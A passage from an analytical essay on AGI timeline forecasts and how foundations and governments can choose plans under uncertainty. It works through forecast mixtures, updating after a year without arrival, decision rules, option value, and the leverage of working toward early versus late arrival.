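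The measurement is less certain than these forecasts might suggest. METR's central estimate was that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and other choices of method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

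Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers far more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. One model suggests that if that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no extra help from AI.

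Tadepalli also doubts the employees' reports. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best models, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3. That figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because researchers were comparing the best models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 7 is too large to ignore. Google DeepMind's recent return to the front of the field is another reason for doubt, since its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

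Tadepalli's most important objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon do AI research, but expect progress elsewhere to wait for data that must be collected in the outside world. METR did not study that step. Suppose its report raises someone's probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 from 30% to 60%. If they think there is a 50% chance that such a system would lead within a year to AI that beats experts at everything, their probability of reaching that point by the end of 2029 along this path rises from 15% to 30%. For someone who puts the second step at 20%, it rises from 6% to 12%. Both should move their forecasts earlier, but the gap between them grows from 9 to 18 percentage points.

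The evidence of 2026 therefore justifies moving probability into the next three years, but not removing most of it from the 2040s. Even some people with the earliest forecasts widen their models' estimates. In August, Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, mainly to allow for factors the model leaves out. Lifland had similarly moved the *AI 2027* model's date for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and thinks 2030 now looks closer to the truth. Mowshowitz considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but not the baseline, and would reject any plan that needs more time than that or has no fallback if AI takes longer.

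### Combining three forecasts

A planner can combine several forecasts into one distribution, called a mixture, by averaging their probabilities for each time window. Epoch AI combined published forecasts this way, weighting each by how much Epoch's staff trusted it. Epoch warned that the weights were rough and that the forecasts were for slightly different things.

The mixture below gives equal weight to the forecasts from Kokotajlo, Erdil and the LEAP experts in the earlier table. None of these forecasters has published probabilities for all three windows, so some figures are interpolations.

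| Forecaster | Early (by the end of 2029) | Middle (2030–2039) | Late (2040 or later, or never) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Erdil | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| LEAP experts | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Average | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| Rounded for planning | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Patel reports that Kokotajlo gives more than 50% to arrival before 2029. The 65% allows for one more year, and the 10% for late arrival is a guess that reflects how much earlier his forecasts have moved since the start of 2026. Erdil gives 10–20% to arrival in the next three years, and his median of 2040 puts about half his probability in the late window. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply about 20% by 2039 for the LEAP experts. The institute reports no figure for 2029, so the split into 5% and 15% is also a guess.

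The three forecasts also cover different events under different conditions. LEAP's requirement that the system be on sale and widely recognised shifts the mixture later, and Kokotajlo's assumption that nobody slows AI down shifts it earlier, but there is no reason to expect these shifts to cancel out. The mixture is therefore only a rough distribution for the arrival of AI at or above expert level, and differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful. The worked examples that follow use 30%, 25% and 45%.

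This mixture gives a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2039. If the probability is spread evenly across the 2030s, the median falls around the end of 2037, in the least likely of the three windows. The chance of arrival is about 10% per year in the early window and 2.5% per year in the middle one, so someone who planned for the median would be preparing for a period when arrival in any given year is only a quarter as likely as it is now.

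Ord's distribution has almost the same median, 2038, but gives the early window only about half the probability that the mixture does. It puts 10% on AGI by early 2029 and about 20% by early 2031, which implies about 15% for the early window. If Ord and a user of the mixture each told a minister only "2038", the ministers could miss that their advisers disagreed by a factor of two about the probability of AGI in the next three years.

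Equal weights are hard to defend in principle because they give one person at the AI Futures Project as much influence as a whole panel, though the panel's members probably share many of their errors. In the next table, each forecaster in turn gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each. The last row uses equal weights but with Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, which comes to roughly 40% early, 40% middle and 20% late.

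| Weights | Early | Middle | Late or never | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 23% | 47% | 2038 |
| 60% on Kokotajlo | 44% | 24% | 32% | 2032 |
| 60% on Erdil | 26% | 26% | 48% | 2039 |
| 60% on the LEAP experts | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2040s |
| Equal, with Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast | 22% | 28% | 50% | About 2040 |

The median moves by more than a decade, while the middle window stays between 20% and 28%. The main disagreement is over how to divide the remaining probability between the next three years and the 2040s or later. Early arrival is hard to dismiss under any reasonable weights, since getting it below 10% would require putting almost 90% of the weight on the LEAP experts and splitting the rest evenly. Getting the late window below 20% is just as hard and would require relying almost entirely on Kokotajlo.

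### When a year passes without arrival

Suppose it is January 2028 and AGI has not arrived. The planner should remove the probability that the mixture gave to 2027 and scale up the rest until it adds to 100%. This requires a forecast for 2027 alone. If Kokotajlo had given that year a 40% chance, Erdil 7% and the LEAP experts 1%, the average would be 16%. That leaves 14% for 2028 and 2029, 25% for the 2030s and 45% for later, or 84% in total. Dividing each by 0.84 reduces the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 from 30% to about 17%, and raises the chance of arrival after the 2030s from 45% to about 54%. The median moves from around the end of 2037 to the early 2040s.

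The median therefore moves back by several years after only one year has passed, which can look like an excuse. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever without getting higher. He expects people to say in 2028 that timelines were a little longer than they thought, but that AGI is now just around the corner. He proposes agreeing in advance to pause and reconsider if 2028 comes and the situation feels basically the same as it did in June 2025.

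The arithmetic supports part of this. Honest updating produces a later median after a year without arrival, but forecasters who expected arrival should also lose weight in the combined forecast. Kokotajlo gave a 60% chance that 2027 would pass without arrival, Erdil gave 93% and the LEAP experts gave 99%. If each starts with a third of the weight, their weights after that year become about 24%, 37% and 39%. After three years without arrival, using the early-window figures in the table, Kokotajlo's weight would fall to about 17%. That is half of what he started with, which counts against his forecast but is far from refuting it.

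This step is easy to miss when forecasters publish new dates. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2028, a forecast Kokotajlo makes then will leave out 2027, as if he had never given that year a 40% chance. A planner who adopts the new forecast should still give Kokotajlo less weight, but shouldn't remove 2027 again.

Valentine's condition is harder to apply because, as he admits, he can't define "basically the same" precisely. AI has already changed a good deal since June 2025, so 2028 could arrive without AGI and still not feel the same. What happens during a year can also matter more than its ending without AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that evidence from the first three months of 2026 moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier by more than a year. To continue the example, suppose that in January 2028 METR finds that AI research has sped up again, and the planner thinks this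 finding is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by the end of 2029 as if it won't. The 14 points for 2028 and 2029 then count as 42, against 70 for all later dates. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029 becomes 42 out of 112, or about 38%, which is higher than before the quiet year. The factor of three is a judgement, and the planner should write it down before seeing the result, because afterwards it's tempting to choose a number that leaves the plan unchanged.

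### Telling a minister

Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast to a smart policy-maker, who concludes that nobody has any idea when it will happen. It could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "four years". But to a minister, "no idea" sounds like permission to wait, which is a serious drawback.

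A reader of the essay asked for a summary short enough to tell friends. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The mixture gives a 30% chance of arrival before 2030, so "can't rule out" is too weak, and 55% before 2040, for which "probably" is somewhat strong. People also interpret such words differently, so giving the numbers is safer.

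An official could tell the minister that AI at or above expert level has about a three-in-ten chance of arriving by the end of 2029, a one-in-four chance in the 2030s, and a little under an even chance of coming later or never. The official should add that experts disagree strongly, that the numbers are a rough average of their views, and that the numbers will change. It helps to give a concrete description, such as AI that can do the work of the department's best analysts, because the minister may otherwise picture anything from a better chatbot to armed robots.

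Most ministers will then ask for the most likely year. The official can ask which date matters for the decision and give the chance that AGI will arrive before it. If a new regulator would take until the end of 2029 to set up, the minister needs to know there is about a 30% chance that AGI will arrive before the regulator is ready.

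## Choosing a decision rule

A planner who assigns probabilities of 30%, 25% and 45% to early, middle and late arrival still has to estimate how much good each plan would do in each window. The planner then needs a rule for choosing a plan based on these probabilities and estimates. Several reasonable rules exist, and applying them to the same numbers can lead to different choices.

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of three plans. A crash programme funds only work that can be finished within three years, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and tighter controls on existing models. A slow build trains researchers, founds institutions and prepares for a treaty. A mixed plan does some of both. The table shows how much good each plan would do, on an invented scale.

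| Plan | Early (by the end of 2029) | Middle (2030–2039) | Late (2040 or later, or never) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Slow build | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Mixed plan | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The slow build achieves nothing in the early window because its first students are still in training when AGI arrives. The mixed plan does best in the 2030s, when its early tools are still useful and its institutions have started to work.

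### Expected value

A plan's expected value is its benefit in each window multiplied by the probability of that window, added up across the windows. For the crash programme this is 0.30 × 10 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.45 × 1, or 4.2. The mixed plan gets 5.0, and the slow build has the highest expected value, at 5.5. *Decision Theory FAQ* summarises expected utility theory as the view that a rational agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value, where value is measured in "utility", or how good each outcome is for the agent.

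The rule needs a single probability for each window. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, treats probabilities as personal, meaning degrees of belief, which unlike frequencies can apply to something that happens at most once. Most people would rule out a plan if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Savage argued that a careful study of the remaining plans leads almost inevitably back to personal probabilities, even for people who try to do without them. In the table, if the middle window stays at 25%, the mixed plan has the highest expected value only when the chance of early arrival is between 35% and 39%. A foundation that chooses the mixed plan is acting as if it believed the chance was roughly in that range, even if it never stated a probability.

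Under expected value, a benefit of 10 also counts as exactly twice as good as a benefit of 5. A foundation that mainly wants to avoid disaster does not need to abandon the rule for that reason alone, because it can change the scale instead. If the first five points of benefit matter twice as much as the next five, the slow build scores 8.75 and the mixed plan scores 10.

### Two rules that ignore probabilities

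Maximin picks the plan whose worst result is best. The worst result is 1 for the crash programme, 0 for the slow build and 5 for the mixed plan, so maximin picks the mixed plan. The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, whose *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treated a statistical decision as a game between two players. Wald worked with losses instead of benefits, so his version is called minimax and picks the strategy whose largest expected loss is smallest.

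Maximin is sensible against an opponent who attacks a plan's weakest point, but nobody is choosing AGI's arrival date to spoil the foundation's plan. Maximin also gives no way to choose between plans if there is a scenario in which all of them fail. If AGI arrived next month, none of the three plans would have achieved anything, so adding "next month" as a fourth window would give every plan a worst result of 0.

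Minimax regret avoids that problem. A plan's regret in a window is the gap between what it achieves there and what the best available plan would have achieved. The rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Slow build | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed plan | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

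Minimax regret again selects the mixed plan. A window in which nothing works no longer affects the choice, because every plan has zero regret there. The rule goes back to Savage's paper *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), but he later turned against minimax rules in general. The preface to the 1972 edition of his book lists them among the "ill-founded" devices of the statisticians who define probability as long-run frequency.

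Maximin and minimax regret would each give the same answer whether the chance of early arrival was 1% or 99%. That can lead to a poor choice. Suppose the foundation had a fourth plan worth 4.9 in the early window and 10 in each of the others. Maximin rejects it because 4.9 is less than the mixed plan's minimum of 5. Minimax regret rejects it too, because its largest regret is 5.1 and the mixed plan's is still 5. Both rules give up five points in each of the middle and late windows to gain a tenth of a point in the early one.

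Under minimax regret, a rejected plan can also change the ranking of the others. Suppose a reckless plan replaces the fourth one, and is worth −10 if AGI comes early, 0 in the middle window and 16 if it comes late. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret all reject this plan. But it raises the best possible result for late arrival to 16, so the mixed plan's largest regret rises to 11, while the slow build's stays at 10. Minimax regret now selects the slow build, although neither the slow build nor the mixed plan has changed.

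### Robust decision making

Most planners face deep uncertainty, meaning they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities, but can still say that some numbers are more credible than others. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for this situation. In *Shaping the next one hundred years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes apply it to sustainable development. They ask which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

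The method begins with several candidate strategies and many plausible futures. A computer works out how every strategy performs in every future, and Lempert (2015) stresses that the models should not favor any one set of assumptions. Sorting algorithms then look for what the bad results have in common, a step called scenario discovery. The planners can modify the strategy to deal with those conditions and test it again. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with the usual approach of planning for a best-estimate future. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast.

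Robust decision making has no single formula for choosing the best plan. One simple test is to vary the disputed probability and find each plan's largest shortfall. A plan's shortfall is how far its expected value falls below that of the best plan at the same probabilities. In the next table, the chance of arrival in the middle window stays at 25%, the chance of early arrival ranges from 10% to 60%, and the remaining probability goes to late arrival.

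| Plan | Expected value at 10% early | At 30% early | At 60% early | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Slow build | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Mixed plan | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The case for robustness is that with the mixed plan, the foundation gives up half a point if 30% is right but limits the damage if 30% is badly wrong. The plan worth 4.9, 10 and 10 also passes the robustness test, whereas maximin and minimax regret reject it. That plan would have the highest expected value anywhere in this range.

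Planners still have to judge probabilities when they choose the range. If the highest credible chance of early arrival were 50% instead of 60%, the slow build and the mixed plan would tie, each with a largest shortfall of 2.5 points. With a limit below 50%, the slow build would be more robust. The limit depends on how the planner treats the disagreement between forecasters. Five ways of averaging the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the LEAP experts put the chance of early arrival between 20% and 44%. Within that range, the largest shortfall is 1.3 points for the slow build and 1.8 for the mixed plan. But if any one of the three forecasters might be right, the chance could be as low as 5% or as high as 65%, and the largest shortfall becomes 5.4 points for the slow build and 3.6 for the mixed plan. Planners therefore have a good reason to choose the mixed plan if they see a real possibility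 that Kokotajlo is right, but little reason to if they trust the average.

The exercise is useful even when it does not settle the choice. The slow build is best if early arrival is less than 35% likely, and the crash programme is best above 39%. Two trustees who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 25% can stop arguing, because the slow build is best either way. Lempert's slides recommend using the computer like this, to help people talk to each other rather than to dictate conclusions.

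The benefits are at least as uncertain as the probabilities and should be treated the same way. In a reply to Ord's Forethought essay, Ryan Greenblatt argues that work aimed at early arrival usually transfers well to later dates, while work aimed at late arrival transfers less well to early ones. If he is right, the crash programme's benefit of 1 for late arrival is too low. Raising it to 4 gives the programme an expected value of 5.55, just above the slow build's. People also disagree about how much success is worth at different dates, and *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives reasons to expect a less valuable future if AGI comes late.

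### When a mixed plan is a bad compromise

The cautious rules, maximin and minimax regret, can choose a mixed plan that is only second-best in every window. Suppose the foundation's mixed plan were worth 3.5 in the middle window instead of 5. The crash programme would beat it if AGI came early, and the slow build would beat it in the other two windows, but both rules would still choose it. Yet tossing a coin between the crash programme and the slow build would average 5 for early arrival, 3.5 for the middle window and 5.5 for late arrival, which is at least as good as the mixed plan in every window. A compromise has to offer something that the two extremes do not, such as tools from the quick work that the new institutions can use later.

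Many goals also need a minimum effort to succeed. A bill with 45% of the votes does not become law, and if inspections cover only half of a country's data centres, people may just move their work to the other half. If half a budget is too small for either the crash programme or the slow build, the mixed plan achieves nothing in any window and fails under every decision rule.

The rules give different results for the two remaining plans. Maximin selects the crash programme, whose worst result is 1, compared with 0 for the slow build. Minimax regret also selects the crash programme, whose maximum regret is 9, compared with 10 for the slow build. Expected value favours the slow build, as does the test over a range of probabilities, where the slow build's largest shortfall is 4.4 and the crash programme's is 5.1. The two cautious rules therefore select the plan that stakes everything on a window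 with a 30% chance, each by a margin of one point in invented payoffs.

A second foundation would help a good deal, because each could concentrate on one plan. If their benefits add, together they would achieve 10, 7 and 11. Before splitting a budget, a planner should therefore find out whether each half is enough for its plan to succeed, and whether someone else is already funding one of the plans.

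### Ord's objection to minimising regret

Ord thinks a common mistake in planning for AGI is choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he imagines starting another book, only for AI to transform the world three and a half years later, while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible, but he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the risk reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. Slow projects often promise ten times the impact of the quick alternatives. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, adds that even a loss of 50% would be small compared with the differences between projects. Ord thinks people are really asking whether they might end up feeling like a "chump", and that this way of deciding isn't in any textbook on rationality.

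His arithmetic is right, but it does not count against minimax regret as decision theorists define it. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 whenever AI arrives, and the book is worth 10 if it comes out before AI arrives and nothing otherwise. The expected values are 1 and 8. An author who chooses the book can regret at most 1 point, and one who chooses the quick project can regret up to 9. An author following minimax regret would therefore write the book, and only one following maximin would choose the quick project.

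Ord points out that people feel the loss of wasted work more than the loss of a missed opportunity. An author can easily picture a wasted manuscript, but hardly anyone worries about a movement they never founded. The formal rule counts both losses, so it could help correct the bias of anyone drawn to short projects by a dread of wasted effort.

The objection is stronger against the foundation's mixed plan. If the foundation really believes that early arrival is 30% likely, minimising regret lowers its expected benefit by half a point and only protects it from a result it had already taken into account.

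The best reply is that the foundation's 30% is an average of forecasts that disagree widely, so the foundation does not believe it in the way it believes a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Expected value treats the average as settled, so it gives a plan no credit for holding up if one of the forecasters turns out to be right. Expected value also has less authority behind it than its defenders sometimes imply. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) points out that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern never presented expected utility as a universal norm for individual decisions, and that Savage dismissed this reading. Savage meant his theory for what he called small worlds, in which a person can list all the options and outcomes in advance, and nobody can do that for the arrival of AGI.

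The reply shows that the rule has limits, but not that ignoring probabilities is better, which Savage did not believe either. A reasonable procedure is to rank the plans by expected value, check how the ranking changes over the credible probabilities, and accept a lower expected value only if doing so greatly reduces the worst shortfall. The foundation would give up 0.5 points of expected value to reduce its largest shortfall from 4.4 to 2.5. A government that gets one attempt at a national policy could sensibly accept that trade-off. One funder among hundreds has less reason to, because other funders' choices already provide some of the protection. Ord wants society as a whole to hedge against early arrival, but he objects to every individual trying to hedge alone, or everyone making the same bet.

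### Is it worse to prepare too little or too much?

A common argument for planning around early arrival is that being caught unprepared would be so much worse than preparing too soon that planners should act as if AGI were close, even if it probably isn't. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument.

If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies could release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems could fail where lives depend on them, and governments could pass chaotic rules in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, those who prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing laboratories, trained staff and monitoring, all of which would have been useful anyway.

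On the other hand, money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present problems or beneficial uses of AI. Badly designed rules can also do lasting damage. Large companies can absorb compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up, and barriers to open-source development would leave power with a few leading laboratories. Rules might also stop people from using today's AI for defence, for example against hackers. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, whereas everyone would notice a catastrophe and ask who had failed to prevent it. The asymmetry argument also sets no limit on safety spending, since any amount looks small next to the losses from a possible catastrophe.

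A little algebra provides one. Let p be the chance of early arrival, U the harm that a measure would prevent if AGI came early, and O the loss from having taken the measure if it did not. The measure is worth taking if:

p × U > (1 − p) × O

At a 30% chance of early arrival, U has to be about 2.3 times as large as O. The required ratio rises to nine at 10% and 99 at 1%. The argument therefore depends on the probability, although a modest asymmetry is enough at 30%. If the measure does damage regardless of when AGI arrives, as a ban on useful defensive tools would, the condition becomes p × U > O, and the required ratio at 30% rises to 3.3.

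U is the harm that this particular measure would prevent, which may be a tiny part of the harm from the whole catastrophe. The first independent laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities might catch most of those that testing can find. A fifth would catch little that the others had missed, so its U could easily be too small to justify funding it, even though the catastrophe is as large as ever. Testing each measure separately therefore gives planners a point at which to stop, which they would never reach by comparing the whole safety budget with human extinction.

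The foundation's table contains almost no asymmetry, since the slow build falls ten points short of the best plan if AGI comes early and the crash programme falls nine short if it comes late. If success under early arrival mattered twice as much, the benefits in the early column would double, and the crash programme would have an expected value of 7.2, against 6.5 for the mixed plan and 5.5 for the slow build. Someone who finds the asymmetry argument convincing can therefore adjust the benefits to reflect it and still use expected value. Also switching to a more cautious rule for the same reason would count the danger twice.

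Sarma and colleagues generally look for actions that are valuable whenever AGI arrives, rather than choosing a side. They make an exception for security, arguing that policies against dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be substantially worse than building testing facilities too soon. That reasoning seems right for testing, which is fairly cheap and easy to scale back, but it is much less convincing for a licensing system that could entrench today's largest companies for decades.

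### Paying to keep a choice open

So far we have assumed that the foundation chooses once and cannot revise its choice. In practice, it can often change course as evidence arrives, and the extra expected benefit of being able to do so is called option value.

If the foundation could learn the arrival window before choosing a plan, it would get 10 points for early arrival, 5 for the middle window and 10 for late arrival, for an expected value of 8.75. Without knowing the window, the best expected value it can get is 5.5. Any combination of forecasts, warnings and flexibility is therefore worth at most 3.25 points, and the foundation should never give up more than that for it.

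A realistic option is worth less. Suppose the foundation chooses the slow build but keeps a crash programme on standby, with a small team, a reserve of money and signed agreements with the AI companies. Suppose also that if AGI is going to come early, there is a 50% chance of a clear warning in time, and that the late-starting crash programme would then achieve 8 points instead of 10. The standby adds 0.30 × 0.50 × 8, or 1.2 points, to the slow build's expected value, so it is worth having if maintaining it takes away less than that. If maintaining it takes away half a point in every window, the combined plan is worth 6.2, compared with 5.5 for the slow build alone and 5.0 for the mixed plan. The combined plan's largest shortfall over the range from 10% to 60% is 2.5, the same as the mixed plan's.

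False alarms reduce the gain. If one in ten of the middle and late cases also produced a warning, and the foundation abandoned the slow build each time, the expected value would fall to about 5.8. An option is worth most when the planner is very unsure, will learn something in time to use it, and would act on it. If the foundation's trustees would stick with the slow build even after a warning, the standby team would be a waste of money.

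Keeping options open takes money and attention, and some plans work only if people commit to them. For example, few good researchers will move to a new institute if its funder reserves the right to close it each year. Choosing the path with the most branches is therefore not always a good approach when the future is unknown, although one reader of Ord's essay suggested that it is.

Planners can also build flexibility into a policy. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a safety valve for climate policy, which requires emissions to fall but relaxes the requirement if the cost gets too high. An AI law could similarly impose light duties now and heavier ones once models pass a stated test. The legislature would then need to act only once, before the emergency.

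Waiting often destroys the option it is supposed to protect. Ord extends his example of the town beside a volcano to show this. If the eruption comes within a year, there is no time to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. If it comes in ten years, earthworks could save the town, but only if work starts long before the eruption. A mayor who delays the earthworks until the experts agree does not keep that option open. Planners can compare a measure's lead time with the amount of warning they can expect. If the lead time is longer, work has to start before the warning comes, or the measure won't be ready in time.

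Opportunities can also disappear while AGI is still years away. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people could leave for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve. They single out challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early as exceptions. An agreement to share power, for example, is easier to reach while nobody knows who will have most of it, and even a superintelligence could not restore that ignorance once it was gone.

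Some research creates options for other people. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, leads a project to find a fundamentally different way of making AI safe, with much stronger guarantees than present methods offer. The project will probably look irrelevant if AI companies automate their research next year. But Ord imagines a time when governments are frightened enough to consider a treaty delaying superintelligence. If Bengio's team has a credible alternative by then, a delay means getting the benefits of AI later and more safely. Without one, governments may reject the delay because they think it means giving up the benefits for good. The research takes years, so a funder who wants governments to have the choice has to pay for it now.

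## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A year of work usually does more good in some arrival windows than in others, so a budget should not be divided between the three windows by probability alone (30% for early arrival, 25% for the middle window and 45% for late arrival). Leverage is how much good a given amount of work does if a particular arrival date is correct. Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described it roughly as the effect of one person's best efforts over a year if the scenario happens.

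Suppose an engineer on the safety team of a leading AI company would do twice as much good if AGI came by 2029 as if it came in the 2040s. Early arrival is less likely, at 30% compared with 45%, but counting it double gives 60 compared with 45, so she should aim her work at early arrival. A school pupil who will have no influence before 2035 should aim at later arrival, even if the two agree about every probability.

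### Fewer people and more danger

The argument that early arrival is neglected goes back at least to *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, solving it could take ten, a thousand or a million units of effort. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so the value of one extra unit is inversely proportional to the total effort. If AGI comes soon, the total will be small and each unit will be worth more. Only people working now can prepare for early arrival, while many others will have a chance to prepare for late arrival.

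He compared the value of work aimed at AGI arriving soon (S) with the value of work aimed at later arrival (L):

value of S / value of L = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work done by the time AGI arrives. "Soon" meant within 20 years of 2015, and "later" meant the 50 years after that. His colleagues' median guesses for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though early arrival was less likely.

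His other model assumes that work attracts more work. If the field grows exponentially, someone who makes it 1% larger today leaves it 1% larger whenever AGI arrives, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on the field's future size. The median guess was that later arrival had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in this model work aimed at later arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The guesses also varied so much that, in the first model, using the lowest guess for every ratio gives 0.12 and using the highest gives 153.

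Early arrival is probably also more dangerous, because takeoff is likely to be faster and institutions less prepared. But more danger does not always mean more leverage. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as preparation increases. A little extra preparation then raises that chance most when success is 50% likely, and only about a third as much when it is 10% or 90% likely. Leverage therefore nearly triples as the risk of failure rises from 10% to 50%, then falls back to its original level as the risk rises to 90%.

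This helps explain why people who disagree about the danger also disagree about which arrival date to prepare for. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney points out that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, while someone who thinks it very likely may prepare for late arrival as the only real chance of survival. Delaney finds the reasons for preparing for early arrival slightly stronger overall and suggests aiming at the date by which arrival is 30% likely. That date is the end of 2029 under the 30/25/45 mixture and around 2033 under Ord's broader distribution.

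Predictability and access are also reasons to put effort into early arrival. According to one answer to Kokotajlo's 2020 question, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, we have a good idea which projects will build AGI if it comes soon, and some people concerned about safety already work there. If it comes later, a company less sympathetic to those concerns or a national government might build it.

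### Forethought's reply

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill dispute the case for prioritizing early arrival in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they present as a rough research note. They consider scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They argue that with more time, people who care about safety can train more researchers, raise more money and understand the problem better. A footnote to the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, cites estimates that the effective altruism movement's membership grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and its committed funds by 24% a year, excluding money from the failed exchange FTX. Over ten years, a group's resources would multiply by 2.6 if they grew 10% a year, and by 6.2 if they grew 20% a year.

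A group's growth helps less if everyone else's effort grows too, and Taylor and MacAskill accept that governments and other funders will do more if AGI comes late. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns, if a group and the whole field both grow tenfold, the group does ten times as much work but each unit is worth a tenth as much, so the two effects cancel. Growth favours focusing on late arrival only if the group's share of all the work rises, or if better understanding makes each unit more effective.

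Their more original point concerns what success is worth. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is a good one:

value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

To estimate the last term, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all the expected value lies in reaching something close to the best possible future. They set four conditions for reaching it. First, no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources. Second, no war or engineered pandemic derails civilisation. Third, enough people with good enough values have power. Fourth, society doesn't lock in its values too soon, and it strikes bargains between different values. They estimate the probability of each condition assuming that the earlier ones have been met.

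| Probability | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
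| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's first figure shows where such numbers come from. If AI research is automated by 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, and a 50% chance that extreme concentration of power follows if it does. That adds 5 percentage points of risk. The United States has an 85% chance of gaining such a lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does, which adds about 19 points. The total risk is about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power. For 2045, Taylor lowers the risk of an American coup to 7% but raises China's chance of a decisive lead to 50%.

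Multiplying the four probabilities gives the value of the future. The 2035 future is worth 1.29 times as much as the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. It is worth 1.93 and 1.58 times as much as the 2045 one, according to the published ratios. Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, which lowers the 1.93 to 1.75 but leaves the order unchanged. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each scenario is.

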